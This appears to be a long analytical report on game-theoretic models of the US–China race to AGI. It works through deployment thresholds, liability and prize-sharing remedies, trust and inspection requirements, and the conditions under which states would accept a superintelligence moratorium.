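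The harm from a catastrophe cancels out completely only in the first row. A state that puts the chance of mutual restraint at 10%, and fears a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, won't deploy unless its AGI is worth more than 102.

Waiting can also help if the rival deploys later. Suppose the rival would use the extra time for safety research and raise its chance of success from 50% to 60%. With *D* at 100, the first state's threshold rises from 2 to 22, because its system is now the less safe one. Tan leaves such questions of timing for later research. The value of AGI changes over time in his model, but he derives both thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment.

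### The race already under way

Tan anticipates the main objection in his reply to Abraham and colleagues, who find that mutual restraint can be stable when the shared harm is large enough. He says that the countries in their model choose before the race begins, whereas those in his are already racing, so the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice" (*q* = 0 in the table's terms).

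In both models, the shared harm cancels out of the decision when the rival is certain to race. The models differ in whether the rival might do something else. Abraham and colleagues also have a version in which countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so their argument isn't limited to the period just before a race.

"Under way" can also mean either that a rival is spending heavily on research or that it may be about to deploy a system with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The United States and China are plainly spending heavily on research, but Tan's payoffs require that a rival be about to deploy such a system. A government can fund research for years while still being open to persuasion about whether to deploy.

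A stronger defence of Tan's result reasons backward from the future. Suppose that both states are holding back, that *D* is 100, and that everyone expects the value of AGI to climb steadily past the survival threshold of 102. At 102 either state could deploy without expecting a loss, and the one that came second would get −50. Each would therefore prefer to deploy at 101, at an expected loss of only 0.5. Since both can foresee this, each would prefer to deploy at 100, and so on down to 2, where being first is no better than being second. Restraint therefore breaks down even though both states began by holding back. Tan describes the last step of this process. He expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while neither state is close to deployment, but to set off a sprint once a state sees that its rival is nearly ready.

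Restraint unravels only if a moment will come when a state would want to deploy even if its rival never did. If AGI can never be worth more than 50 and *D* is 100, no such moment comes while π stays at 0.5, and both states can hold back indefinitely. If *D* is only 10, the survival threshold is 12 and restraint unravels. A larger catastrophe can therefore deter in this fuller version of the game. But safety research can undo the effect by raising π. If π reaches 0.99 while *D* stays at 100, the survival threshold falls to about 2, and the prospect of reaching that point could start the rush early.

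Earlier work on ordinary investments also suggests that the result depends on what can happen after the first move. In Weeds's own model, investing only starts a firm's research, and its rival can respond by starting too. Each firm may therefore hold back for fear of setting off a patent race. For some parameter values, joint delay and a rush to invest are both equilibria, and both firms do better by delaying. Weeds calls the rush in these cases "attack as a means of defence" and thinks it somewhat irrational.

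*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) treats the problem more generally and includes what two firms earn before either invests. Steg finds that firms can destroy value by trying to preempt each other. They can sometimes avoid this in equilibrium, but at times no equilibrium allows further delay. In Tan's model, rivals cannot respond because the first deployment ends the race. That assumption is reasonable for deploying an AGI that brings immediate dominance, but it fits the preceding years of research poorly, because a laboratory that speeds up then can expect its rivals to notice and follow.

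### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and he proposes two ways of changing them. His benchmark is a planner who adds the two states' payoffs and therefore counts a catastrophe as a loss of 2*D*. With *S* at 0, the planner would deploy only once the value reached [*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*]/π. In the example, this threshold is 22 if *D* is 10 and 202 if *D* is 100.

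The first remedy is a private liability that the leader pays if its AGI proves unsafe. Because only the leader pays it, the liability doesn't cancel out. Tan shows that a liability of 2*D* raises the deployment threshold to the planner's level. A liability of *D* would be enough to raise it to the original survival threshold, 12 or 102. Even with a liability of 2*D*, the leader expects a loss when it deploys. With *D* at 10, it deploys at 22 with an expected payoff of −5, the same as the follower's. The two states together break even only if the leader's expected liability payment of 10 is not counted as a loss.

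Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so Tan wants the leader to deposit it beforehand, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. The leader would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. In his formula, though, the leader pays only if the AGI fails. If the leader is sure to forfeit the deposit for deploying without a certificate, 2(1 − π)*D* is enough to reach the planner's threshold. When π is 0.5, that is half as much as Tan requires.

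Tan accepts that either sum would far exceed what any company or state could pay if *D* is the cost of global ruin. He expects liability to work best against severe but survivable failures, and argues that smaller deposits would still raise the threshold. He concedes that a state might willingly forfeit a large deposit to gain dominance.

The second remedy is to share the prize by raising *S*, for instance through a windfall clause. The next table shows the effect in the same example. It has only one column for the deployment threshold, which doesn't depend on *D*.

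| Follower's share, *S* | Deployment threshold | Survival threshold, *D* = 10 | Survival threshold, *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 102 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 | 136 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 170 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 23.5 | 200 |

Modest sharing does little. Giving the follower a quarter of the value raises the deployment threshold only from 2 to 4, and the suicide region gets wider, because the leader now keeps less and needs a more valuable AGI to break even. The region closes when the share reaches

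*S* = (1 − π)*D*/[*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*],

which is about 45% if *D* is 10 and 49.5% if *D* is 100. Tan derives this formula by matching the deployment threshold to the planner's. Solving the corrected condition for the suicide region gives the same share, so the error in the draft does not affect this remedy.

At an equal split, neither state gains by deploying first, and the threshold becomes infinite. Restraint also no longer breaks down, because neither state minds coming second. Tan therefore recommends combining prize-sharing with monitoring, to prevent a final race to deploy. But the winner would have to share the prize after it has won, and if AGI brings the dominance that Tan assumes, nobody could force it to. A windfall clause is more credible between companies under one government than between two rival states.

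Liability has a similar problem, because somebody must hold the deposit and judge whether a system is safe. *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race*, which builds on Tan's model, argues that all his remedies need an authority with coercive power, and that none exists above states. It instead proposes a voluntary intermediary that would help laboratories share computing power and data, charge them for the extra risk caused by their faster progress, and spend the money on safety research.

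That scheme would have to make AGI extremely safe. If the winner takes everything, safety research cannot close the suicide region while any risk of catastrophe remains. If the follower gets a tenth of the value and *D* is 100, π must reach 99.875%. The money must also go to research that doesn't also speed up AI development. The proposal includes a proof that, without this condition, expanding the scheme does not make it work.

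## When fear makes mutual restraint stable

Tan's result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival might hold back instead, the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out, and enough fear of it can make restraint stable. Abraham and colleagues show how this works in a game between two countries.

### The RAND game

Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which moves resources away from managing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It gets *A*, and the other, which can still adopt the technology later, gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe lowers both countries' payoffs by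 *c*.

If the rival holds back, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That increase, the gain from speed, is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but the country also loses *c* by accelerating. If the rival accelerates, accelerating too raises the chance of being first from *x* to 0.5. The gain from speed is the same, but there is no extra loss, because both countries will lose *c* anyway.

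If the gain from speed is larger than *c*, each country does better to accelerate no matter what the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, the game is a coordination game. The next table gives one country's payoffs when *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, which makes the gain from speed 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
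| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 5.6 | −8.4 |
| It holds back alone | 3.4 | 2.4 | −11.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 | −10 |

When the cost *c* is 1, a country does better by accelerating alone than under mutual restraint. When *c* is 2 it no longer does, and when *c* is 16 accelerating alone is disastrous. But in every column, a country whose rival accelerates gets 1.6 more by accelerating too. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium however large *c* is, even though enough fear makes mutual restraint a second, better equilibrium.

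Abraham and colleagues' model probably makes restraint look harder than it is, because it subtracts *c* from both *A* and *B*, as if the winner kept its advantage over the loser through a catastrophe. If a catastrophe destroyed the prize, as in the 2013 Oxford model, the gain from speed would shrink as the danger grew.

### How much trust restraint needs

A country in the coordination game has to guess what its rival will do. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how confident it must be, but this report derives the answer from their payoffs.

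Let *t* be the probability that the rival holds back. If it does, holding back is better than accelerating by *c* minus the gain from speed. If it does not, holding back is worse by the gain from speed. Weighting the two by their probabilities and simplifying, a country should hold back if

*t* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*.

In the example, a country needs 80% confidence that its rival will hold back when *c* is 2, but only 10% when *c* is 16. When *c* is below 1.6, the formula gives more than 100%, so even certainty that the rival will hold back is not enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

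Wagman likewise argues, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The confidence needed depends on more than fear. If acceleration gave less of an edge, with *x* at 0.4 instead of 0.3, the trust needed at a cost of 2 would fall from 80% to 40%. Halving the winner's advantage, *A* − *B*, would have the same effect.

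The threshold also falls if a second racer adds to the danger. If one accelerating country causes a harm of 2 and two together cause 3, the trust needed drops from 80% to 60%. If two cause 3.6 or more, a country does at least as well by holding back whatever its rival does, and the equilibrium in which both race disappears.

### Playing round after round

Countries can change their minds before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round. Each round has a fixed chance of producing AGI, which ends the game with the payoffs above. Until then, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI, and these depend on who is accelerating.

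In the simplest case, each country picks a strategy and keeps it. What matters then is the average number of rounds before AGI arrives, which is nine if the chance is 10% per round. Mutual restraint is stable if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c* < (rounds before AGI) × (interim return from holding back − interim return from accelerating alone).

Interim returns can therefore make restraint unstable even when fear alone would make it stable. At a cost of 2, the left side is −0.4 in the example, so restraint is stable if interim returns are equal. If accelerating alone earns just 0.1 more per round, the right side is −0.9 and restraint fails. Conversely, at a cost of 1, fear alone does not make restraint stable, but an interim advantage of 0.1 per round for caution does. Companies that sell each new model as they build it are probably closer to the case where accelerating earns more.

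Countries can also respond to what the other did. In the version Abraham and colleagues work through, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, their condition reduces to

*c* > (chance that AGI arrives in a round) × (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The threat of punishment makes restraint much easier. A country that breaks the agreement is ahead only until its rival reacts, and then it is in the dangerous race without a lead. In the example, if the chance of AGI is 10% per round, *c* needs to exceed only 0.16, a tenth of the single-round threshold.

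A round is best understood as the time it takes to notice a breach and respond. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in any year. Then *c* must exceed 0.8 if a country needs a year to notice that its rival has sped up, but only 0.09 if it needs a month. Abraham and colleagues say that punishment can work only if countries can detect cheating, and these numbers show that the speed of detection matters too.

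The threat of punishment deters less as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of AGI, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Suppose instead that the chance rises each year and *c* is 1. Once it passes 62.5% per round, a country gains by accelerating no matter what punishment is threatened. Both countries can foresee this, so restraint unravels back to the first round, as it can in the race to deploy. If *c* is above 1.6, the unravelling never starts, because accelerating alone would be a mistake even in the final round, when there is no threat of punishment.

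Repetition has the opposite effect in models by Philip Root, also at RAND. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when he adds cumulative risks, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. In both RAND studies, restraint becomes stable only when the payoffs include the shared danger.

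### When restraint means building nothing

In the RAND game somebody always builds AGI, and restraint only makes it slower and safer. A philosophy teacher considers a full pause in the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens, and both get 0. If one side builds it, that side wins *W* unless it loses control, which has probability *P* and costs everyone *D*. Building alone is then worth (1 − *P*)*W* − *PD*. That is below 0, and a mutual pause is stable, when

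*P* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

(The post writes *D* as a negative number, but here it is the size of the loss.) If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, *P* must exceed 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post compares these thresholds with statements by the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero".

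The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose. When both sides pause, nobody loses, so a fear of losing gives neither side a reason to break the pause. The post concludes that this fear can never turn the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

That is correct, but the more a side fears losing, the more confident it needs to be that its rival will pause, and the post does not calculate by how much. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, as the post assumes, a side should pause when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is four times as bad as that, it needs to be 67% confident. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, it needs to be 80% confident.

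A risk only just above the post's threshold does not help much either. With *P* at 10% and *D* at nine times *W*, a side would have to be completely certain that its rival would hold back. If it thought a catastrophe was 99 times as bad as winning is good, 9% confidence would be enough. So whether Amodei's or Musk's 10% estimate supports a pause depends on how they weigh the two outcomes.

One commenter on the post pointed out that the benefit of winning could equal or exceed the harm of a catastrophe, since the winner might shape the whole future. The commenter first thought that real decision-makers do not reason this way, but then reconsidered, because fast progress might determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who believes this has a threshold much closer to 50%.

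Another exchange under the post, by contrast, concerns its assumption that only the winner's AI matters. If a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, pausing can be the best choice whatever the rival does, over a range of probabilities. Suppose that two racing sides both release their systems, each with its own independent chance of going wrong. With *D* at nine times *W*, pausing becomes dominant and the bad equilibrium disappears once *P* passes 11%, just above the 10% at which a mutual pause first becomes stable.

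### Turning the case for racing against itself

Katzke and Futerman derive the coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma, without estimating any probabilities. They start from the premises of people who want the United States to race, who assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these premises are true, the race is self-defeating.

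If both hold, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how far the project had got, or thought they could win the race. If they did not understand what superintelligence meant, there would be no reason to race. They would probably know how far a project that size had got. If they thought they could win, the race would be so close that there would be no time to spare for safety.

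The next danger is loss of control, since a system that could overwhelm every military would also threaten its makers if it escaped them. Progress would probably have to be very fast for the system to have such an advantage over other advanced AI systems too, and control is hardest when progress is fast. The last danger is domestic. The few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

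It matters that all three dangers fall on a state that races alone. A race that is merely worse for everyone when both sides join it can still be a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, run into exactly this. They begin with the payoffs that they think advocates of racing have in mind:

| | Original payoffs | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize |
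|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column includes the added risks of a race, such as takeover by a misaligned AI, misuse, preventive war and the gradual transfer of power to machines, but racing is still dominant. The last column gives racing alone a lower value, because a lead may not bring domination. A rival slightly behind might still defend itself, steal the model or sabotage the project.

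Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their model it is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with the slightest doubt about its rival should still race. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but the problem comes from a tie in that order. They mention in a footnote, but don't pursue, the possibility that human extinction is much worse than a rival's dominance, which could break the tie. If that lowered the value of racing alone to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, a state would need to be 50% confident that its rival would hold back for holding back to make sense.

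Their better argument is that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, both by frightening it and by convincing it that mutual restraint is hopeless. Believing that a race is inevitable can therefore help cause one. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is. As of mid-2025, they thought that no race to AGI had yet begun, pointing to modest government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the many openly published models. That evidence dates quickly, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

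Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also call mutual restraint the rational choice for the US and China. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare the contest to a stag hunt too, but for them part of the prize is avoiding mistakes, such as escalating because each side overestimates the other. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish actor. If she is right, the apparent temptation to race comes partly from misjudging the prize.

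### Why others think racing is still the better choice

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake. In his view, being months behind could mean being behind for good, so any treaty would be too easy to break out of. In the trust formula, if the cost of a catastrophe and the winner's advantage both rise tenfold, the trust a country needs does not change. If only the winner's advantage rises tenfold, the trust needed at a cost of 16 goes from 10% to 100%. A stronger belief in powerful AI therefore supports restraint only if it raises the perceived cost of a catastrophe proportionally more than the perceived advantage of winning.

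The Lowy Institute article makes a stronger claim, that states see the loss of sovereignty as worse than shared destruction. Suppose a country thinks losing is exactly as bad as a catastrophe. In the RAND game, *c* is then the probability of a catastrophe times the harm that separates winner from loser, and that harm cancels out of the formula. With *x* at 0.3, the trust needed is 20% divided by the probability of catastrophe. Restraint can be stable only if that probability is above 20%, and at 50% it takes 40% trust. Fear can still work on such states, but only if they think a catastrophe is quite likely, and making it sound worse won't change their decision.

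Hunter Ash, whose 2026 argument prompted the LessWrong post, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, but he thinks someone who fears AGI has to treat building it as the same act as using it. Like Tan, he thinks no second strike is possible against a rival that secretly builds a safe AGI. He therefore thinks deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%.

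The post replies that 50% is the right figure only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. It also disputes the contrast with nuclear weapons. In its example, two nuclear powers get 0 each if neither strikes. A country that strikes first gets −2, because its victim retaliates. A country that expects to be struck gets −4 by striking too and −5 by refraining, since its own attack would weaken the other's. Mutual restraint is therefore one of two equilibria here too, and it depends on each side expecting the other to refrain. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI is a different kind of game, but it doesn't address Ash's point about secrecy, because a training run may be easier to miss than a missile launch.

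Some on this side think racing could be beneficial rather than a regrettable necessity. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable. If she is right, acceleration harms both sides less than the models above assume, or even benefits them.

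### What inspections can do

Ash also thinks nobody could enforce a treaty. Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful, because inspections can change what each country believes about its rival.

How good the inspections must be depends on how frightened the countries are. Suppose inspectors never raise a false alarm but sometimes miss a secret race. The fewer races they miss, the more a clean report reassures a country. The next table uses the RAND example to show what share of secret races inspectors would have to catch for a clean report to justify restraint. The figures are this reference's own.

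| Cost, *c* | Trust needed | Country starts with 30% trust | Country starts with 5% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 89% | 99% |
| 4 | 40% | 36% | 92% |
| 16 | 10% | None | 53% |

Only the rows towards the bottom of the table support Katzke and Futerman's view that inspections could be far from perfect. Where fear is modest or suspicion is strong, inspections have to be very good.

Katzke and Futerman add that rational states could earn each other's trust simply by showing that they are rational, since neither would have a reason to cheat. That doesn't follow, because two rational states will still race if each doubts that the other will hold back.

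Inspections can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival often reveal too much. This tradeoff is easiest to manage when the banned activity looks different from civilian work and is not integrated into the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think that building superintelligence meets both, because it needs enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because nothing in the economy depends on a system that doesn't exist yet. They concede that this could change if developers learn to train such systems on smaller or scattered hardware. Martin and Kelly, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), likewise argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that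 outsiders can verify and audit.

The historical precedents are mixed. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where a shared danger led adversaries to restrain themselves. But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing it.

If inspectors find a secret race, someone has to act. Katzke and Futerman expect the prospect of war to be enough to enforce restraint. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues would make the threat explicit, with each state ready to sabotage any rival project that aims at superintelligence. In game-theoretic terms, this lowers the payoff for racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat of sabotage could delay a race but would not work for long, since better algorithms and chips would eventually make big data centres unnecessary.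 They also worry about escalation. If projects became too secure for covert sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and a state might launch one because it misjudged what a data centre was doing.

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), the AI policy researcher David Manheim argues that any treaty would be unstable because the advantage from breaking it is so large. He proposes a public agreement that anyone who defects should lose more than they gained, with the punishment coming after the race. The enforcer could be the superintelligence itself, if it turned out to be roughly aligned with human values and took the agreement as a guide to what people wanted. The agreement would take little to adopt, but it works only against a defector whose AI serves humanity at large. It would not deter a state that built its AI to obey that state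 alone.

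## How bad a catastrophe must seem before states pause

In the RAND game, two countries can hold back once the shared harm outweighs the gain from speed. Roussel and colleagues ask how large that harm must be, compared with the value of winning, before states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. They are replying to critics who think no state would ever accept one. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

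### The choice and the payoffs

Two states each choose once whether to pause or race. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both get −*C*. This loss can be larger than the value of winning, unlike in the 2013 Oxford model.

A state that pauses has a safety level, *s*, of 1, and a state that races has one of 0.85. As in 2013, only the winner's safety level matters, so a racing winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. If the rival's safety level is *s*′, a state's expected payoff is

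(chance of winning) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (chance of losing) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*].

The chance of winning follows the same curve as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. The uncertainty, σ (sigma), is the inverse of decisiveness, *m*, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10. If both states race or both pause, the lead in performance is the capability gap, Δ. If one state races while the other pauses, racing adds 0.15 to its performance.

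The next table gives one state's payoffs when the two states are equally capable, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. The figures follow from the paper's formulas.

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a coordination game. In the third column, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

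### Where the thresholds come from

Suppose the rival pauses. A state that also pauses wins safely half the time, with no risk of catastrophe. If it races instead, it wins safely 69.5% of the time, but there is a 12.3% risk of catastrophe. Racing adds 19.5 percentage points to its chance of winning safely and 12.3 points to the risk of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if *C* is below 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6.

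If the rival races, a state that also races wins safely 42.5% of the time and faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the state pauses instead, it wins safely only 18.2% of the time, and the risk falls to 12.3% because the racing rival sometimes loses. Pausing lowers the chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the risk by 2.7 points, so it makes sense only if *C* is above about 8.9.

Two equal states will therefore both race if *C* is below 1.6. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, both will pause without needing that trust. Measured against a safe win, a catastrophe is 2.6 times as bad as losing when *C* is 1.6 and about ten times as bad when *C* is 8.9.

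In general, a state pauses against a pausing rival if

*C* > *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*Q*/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and against a racing rival if

*C* > *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)*Q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *s* is 0.85, *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, and *Q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. *Q* is smaller for the leader than for the laggard, so the two formulas give four thresholds.

### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, it is stable for both sides to pause and also for both to race. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The next table gives the values of *C* for each world, again with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1.

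| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The Trust world disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 that racing adds to performance. Beyond that point, both race if *C* is low enough. Otherwise, the leader is safe enough to pause whatever the laggard does, and the only question is whether the laggard pauses too.

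At a gap of 0.2 and a *C* of 3, the laggard races. It has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause, and racing raises that to 38%. Winning after racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, but the laggard's expected payoff still rises from 0.12 to 0.15. The leader knows this and pauses anyway. If it raced too, it would win 88% of the time instead of 62%, but the total risk would be 15% instead of under 6%, and its expected payoff would be 0.30 instead of 0.45.

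Opponents of a moratorium fear this outcome most. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites US House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying there could be no moratorium without losing the edge to China. In the model, Johnson is right that the leader gives up part of its edge, but that loss alone does not settle whether to pause. Qi also quotes Chinese experts who read the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China, so China might not see a pause by the leader alone as restraint.

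The leader stays cautious only because the game ends after one choice. If the laggard used the pause to catch up, the leader in the example would go back to racing once the gap fell below about 0.14. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that in a longer game, pausing would stay rational until the gain from more safety work fell below the gain from acting first.

On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead, days after the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The table also shows that the effect of holding a rival back depends on *C*. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.2 moves the two states from Trust to Safe Harmony if *C* is 5, but from Trust to Subversion, where a mutual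 pause is no longer possible, if *C* is 3.

### Luck and the size of the prize

Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Racing alone then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 68% instead of 82%, so the state gains less from it. Halving σ to 0.05 raises the lower threshold only to 2.2 but the upper one to 53, so in a very decisive race, whether states pause depends almost entirely on trust.

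In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures how much luck affects which state builds superintelligence first. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one of the two states always wins. Doubt about whether superintelligence can be built would not change the thresholds, because if it cannot, a state ends up in the same position whether it paused or raced.

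A smaller winner's advantage also favours pausing. With *W* at 0.7 and σ back at 0.1, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If *W* is below about 0.39, a mutual pause between equals is stable even when *C* is 0. But governments do not talk as if *W* were small. President Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

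### What counts as a pause

The assumption that most favours pausing is that a pausing state can still win. When two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of building superintelligence, and whichever builds it causes no catastrophe. This describes careful development after a temporary halt, but the moratorium that campaigners want would last until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely, which may take a very long time.

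Suppose instead that a state that pauses builds nothing, and that a mutual pause leaves things as they are. If a state values the present no more than a safe defeat, *C* must be above 5.7 for a mutual pause to be stable. If it values the present half as much as a safe win, *C* need only be above 2.3. In both cases, the upper threshold disappears, and so does Subversion. As in the RAND game, even a state that dreads a catastrophe then needs to trust its rival before it will pause.

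In the model, pausing also removes all the danger. If a pausing winner still had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and racing gave the same speed advantage as before, the thresholds for equal states would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.7 and 13.8.

The model also restricts states to two options. Roussel and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that governments decide in coarse steps, and they attribute the Trust and Subversion worlds partly to it. If two equal states with a *C* of 3 are both pausing, neither would gain by dropping to 85% of full precautions, but a state that trimmed its precautions to 98% would raise its expected payoff from 0.500 to 0.506. The other would then trim a little more, and this would continue until both were at 80%, with a 20% risk, which is worse than the "race" in the original model.

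Small steps can also help a moratorium. When *C* is above 4, a state no longer gains by trimming its precautions. Two states that start out racing each gain by adding a little more caution than the other, until both reach full precautions, and neither has to take a leap of trust. So the wide band between 1.6 and 8.9, where the outcome depends on trust, results partly from making states choose between full precautions and almost none. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, to continue with more safety, and guess that it would be rational only in a narrow zone. The calculations above suggest that this option could change the results more than they expect.

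### A risk fixed at 15%

Roussel and colleagues vary the severity of a catastrophe but fix its probability at 15%, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The surveys are thin support for the exact figure because respondents were judging the future as a whole, while the 15% in the model is the risk from a state that races with ordinary precautions, compared with one that does not.

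A government's own estimate could be much lower. The next table gives the thresholds for equal states at other levels of risk, with the speed gained by racing unchanged. The figures are this report's own calculations.

| Risk if a racing state wins | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | *C* above 38 | *C* above 171 |
| 5% | *C* above 6.8 | *C* above 32 |
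| 15% | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 30% | *C* above 0.3 | *C* above 3.1 |

A leader who accepted the 15% probability of catastrophe and thought extinction a hundred times as bad as defeat would pause unprompted. No major power has paused, so either their leaders put the probability lower, or they do not think the catastrophe would be anything like extinction, or the model leaves out something that matters to them.

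### Whether governments are becoming more afraid

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of a catastrophe is rising, so a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and the statement on extinction risk two months later. A YouGov poll that year found 43% of respondents at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration the next month, and in May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of safety institutes.

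Two of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised the open letter and in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Members of the institute also commented on drafts. The thresholds are correct given the payoffs, and anyone can check them, so the affiliation matters more for the choice of evidence, which leaves more room for judgement.

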